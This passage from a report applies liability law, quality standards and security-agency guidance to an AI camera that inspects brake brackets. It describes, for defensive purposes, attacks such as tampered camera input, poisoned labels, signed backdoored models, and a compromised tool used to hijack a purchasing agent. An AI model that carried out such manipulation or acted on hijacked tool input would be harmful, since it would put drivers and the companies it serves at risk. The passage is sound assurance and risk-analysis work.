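Under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Component makers can be liable too. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If someone tampered with the camera's input so that it missed a cracked bracket, and the bracket then injured a driver, the brake-part maker could try to recover its costs from the attacker, but the attack would not reduce what it owed the driver.

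Quality standards bind suppliers through contracts rather than law. Many car makers require their suppliers to hold certification to IATF 16949, whose inspection requirements apply whether a person, a gauge or a model does the inspecting. The 2016 edition requires measurement-system analysis for the inspection equipment named in the control plan, the document that lists each check on a part. Suppliers must test error-proofing devices with real or simulated failures, keep records and plan what to do if a device fails. They must also verify the version of software they use to control products and processes. Seeded defects and signed model files would help suppliers meet these requirements.

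AS9100, the equivalent for aircraft and space suppliers, requires companies to validate software that controls or measures production before they use it. Revision D also addresses the weakness behind the SAPA case. A company that relies on a supplier's test reports must check that the results meet the requirements, and where raw material poses a significant operational risk, it must also have a process to validate the reports' accuracy. An AI certificate reader can compare results with requirements, but it can't validate that the reports are accurate. The standard's owners have been preparing a successor, IA9100, so suppliers should check which edition their contracts specify.

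AS9100 also requires a process to prevent counterfeit parts and to keep suspect ones from re-entering the supply chain. SAE International sets more detailed requirements in AS5553 for electronic parts and AS6174 for other materials. These cover choosing suppliers, tracing parts to their source, testing, and reporting suspect items. A forged certificate can make a part suspect even if the metal is sound.

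When a defective part has left the plant, the deadline for reporting it depends on the product.

| Product and place | Legal text | Who reports | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 49 CFR Part 573 | Maker of the vehicle or equipment | Five working days after determining that a safety defect exists |
| Cars, EU | Regulation 2018/858, Article 14 | Maker of the vehicle, system or part | Immediately, if the risk is serious |
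| Aircraft, US | 14 CFR 21.3 | Holder of the design or production approval | 24 hours after determining that a reportable defect exists |
| Aircraft, EU | Regulation 748/2012, Part 21 | Holder of the approval | 72 hours after identifying an unsafe condition |
| Medical devices, US | 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer | 30 days after learning of a reportable event, or five working days in urgent cases |
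| Medical devices, EU | Regulation 2017/745, Article 87 | Manufacturer | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, ten for a death, two for a serious public health threat |

These deadlines apply even if the company doesn't yet know whether a defect was accidental or deliberate. If the brake-part maker supplies one bracket to several car makers, the US rule requires the supplier itself to report a safety defect in it. If only one car maker uses the bracket, a report from either company is enough. IATF 16949 also requires the supplier to tell its customer immediately when it has shipped parts that don't meet the specification.

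A small supplier of aircraft parts that holds no approval normally reports to the customer that does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also accepts reports of suspected unapproved parts from anyone. An airline that received a certificate like those AOG Technics forged could report it to the FAA while waiting for the supposed source to reply.

### What the security agencies advise

Two guides are relevant. The first is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guide is for operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it suits an ordinary factory.

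The agencies' guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it is the right choice for the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. The agencies warn that someone can bypass safety measures by manipulating the data, the model or the software that runs it, so access control, auditing and encryption remain necessary. For an inspection line, this is a reason to protect the threshold and the wrapper code as well as the model.

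Three of the agencies' warnings concern everyday use. Changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, so the brake-part maker should retest its camera when it changes foundries. False alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it, which is a reason to keep inspectors in practice with magnetic particle testing even when the camera works well.

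According to the guide, predictive models typically run close to the machines, while language models typically run on the business network, where they may use data exported from the plant. If the plant only allows data to flow outwards, misleading input can still cause a planning model to produce a bad order, but the model can't change a machine's settings.

The second guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers LLM agents and comes from six agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests looking first for a less risky solution, such as dropping a low-value process.

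In one of its invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account took every action. A log of the agent's actions is therefore not enough, and the brake-part maker should also compare each order with a record that the agent can't write to, such as the planner's approved requirements.

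A company can turn several of the agencies' other warnings into purchasing controls. Software should check an agent's permission at every action, because an attacker can exploit an old approval. Agents shouldn't share login keys or keep the same ones indefinitely. Agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, much as the shopping models favoured well-worded products, so the company should approve the list of tools itself. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want humans to keep approving high-impact actions.

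Taken literally, the advice would rule out an LLM agent that buys safety-critical castings without approval. An agent that drafts those orders for a buyer, or reorders cleaning supplies up to a small limit, would fit the advice much better. The agencies put containment ahead of efficiency until testing methods mature. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes them telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to favour resilience and reversibility. An order that the company can cancel for free within 24 hours is therefore a better candidate for automation than one that binds it immediately.

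### An assurance case for the bracket camera

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used similar documents for railways and nuclear plants. For each claim, the company lists its evidence, the assumptions behind that evidence, and the gaps it knows about. The document can help with a customer's audit, and it is just as useful for finding what the company hasn't tested.

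The brake-part maker's case might look like the one below, which uses the invented qualification results from earlier and assumes the maker has since fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model catches at least 99% of cracks like those in the test | It caught all 299 cracked brackets taken at random from production (95% confidence) | Future cracks resemble those in the sample | Cracks under the lug, which the camera can't see |
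| The line runs the version that the plant tested | The inspection computer checks a signature covering the model, threshold and wrapper code | Nobody can reach the signing key from the line | A backdoor from training would carry a valid signature |
| The plant notices a complete failure before brackets leave | One seeded bracket an hour, with finished parts held until the next check | The system treats test brackets like any others | A partial loss of sensitivity, or altered pictures of a few chosen brackets |
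| The bracket that passes is the one that ships | The red team repeated its three successful swaps after the plant put up a barrier, and all failed | Staff keep the barrier closed on every shift | Swaps in the warehouse or during transport |

The line makes about 48 cracked brackets a day, so a system that catches exactly 99% of them would miss about one every two days, or nearly ten a month. The maker can therefore meet its test target and still ship more cracked brackets than is acceptable for a brake part. To ship fewer, it would have to reduce the number of cracks in the castings or add a second inspection. If that inspection caught 90% of the cracked brackets that the camera missed, about one a month would still get through.

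The maker can close the gap under the lug with another camera angle or an ultrasonic test. It can't rule out a backdoor, but it can reduce the risk by comparing the model with one from a different source. Each gap should have a named person who either fixes it or accepts it in writing, and that person shouldn't be the production manager whose bonus depends on output.

The case should also list the events that make it out of date, such as a new foundry, a retrained model, a different threshold or a replacement lens. Someone who didn't build the system should review the case and try to disprove each claim. If the last column is empty, the reviewer should suspect that the search wasn't thorough enough.

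### Risks that no rule requires anyone to test

The laws and standards described here don't explicitly require the brake-part maker to test whether someone could fool its camera with altered pictures, corrupt its training labels or plant a backdoor. They also don't explicitly require it to test the effects of false corrections in supplier certificates or false sales in a forecast. The AI Act covers attacks on high-risk systems, but these tools probably don't fall into that category. IATF 16949 requires tests of whether inspection equipment is consistent and whether it fails, but a poisoned model can pass both.

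The case for a new requirement is that the people harmed by a defective part can't protect themselves from it. A driver can't inspect the bracket, the car maker sees only a certificate, and the plant has no obligation to look for a weakness that would be expensive to fix. The current scope of the high-risk category is also hard to defend on safety grounds, because AI inside a gas appliance can be high-risk while AI that decides whether a brake part is sound may not be.

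The first argument against a new testing requirement is that there is no confirmed public case of someone deliberately misleading a manufacturer's AI. A badly written rule that demanded resistance to altered pictures might lead plants to switch to more robust models that miss more defects in normal use. Compliance also costs money, and another test would be hardest on small suppliers. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because late standards had made them more burdensome than expected.

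A narrower requirement would avoid most of these problems. For safety-critical parts, customers or the quality standards could require a test, once a year and after major changes, in which an authorised tester tries to get known defective parts and false certificates accepted. The test would apply to any inspection method, including a person with a gauge, and the plant would choose how to fix any weaknesses found. It would cover the older frauds as well as attacks on AI, so it would be useful even if those attacks turn out to be rare.
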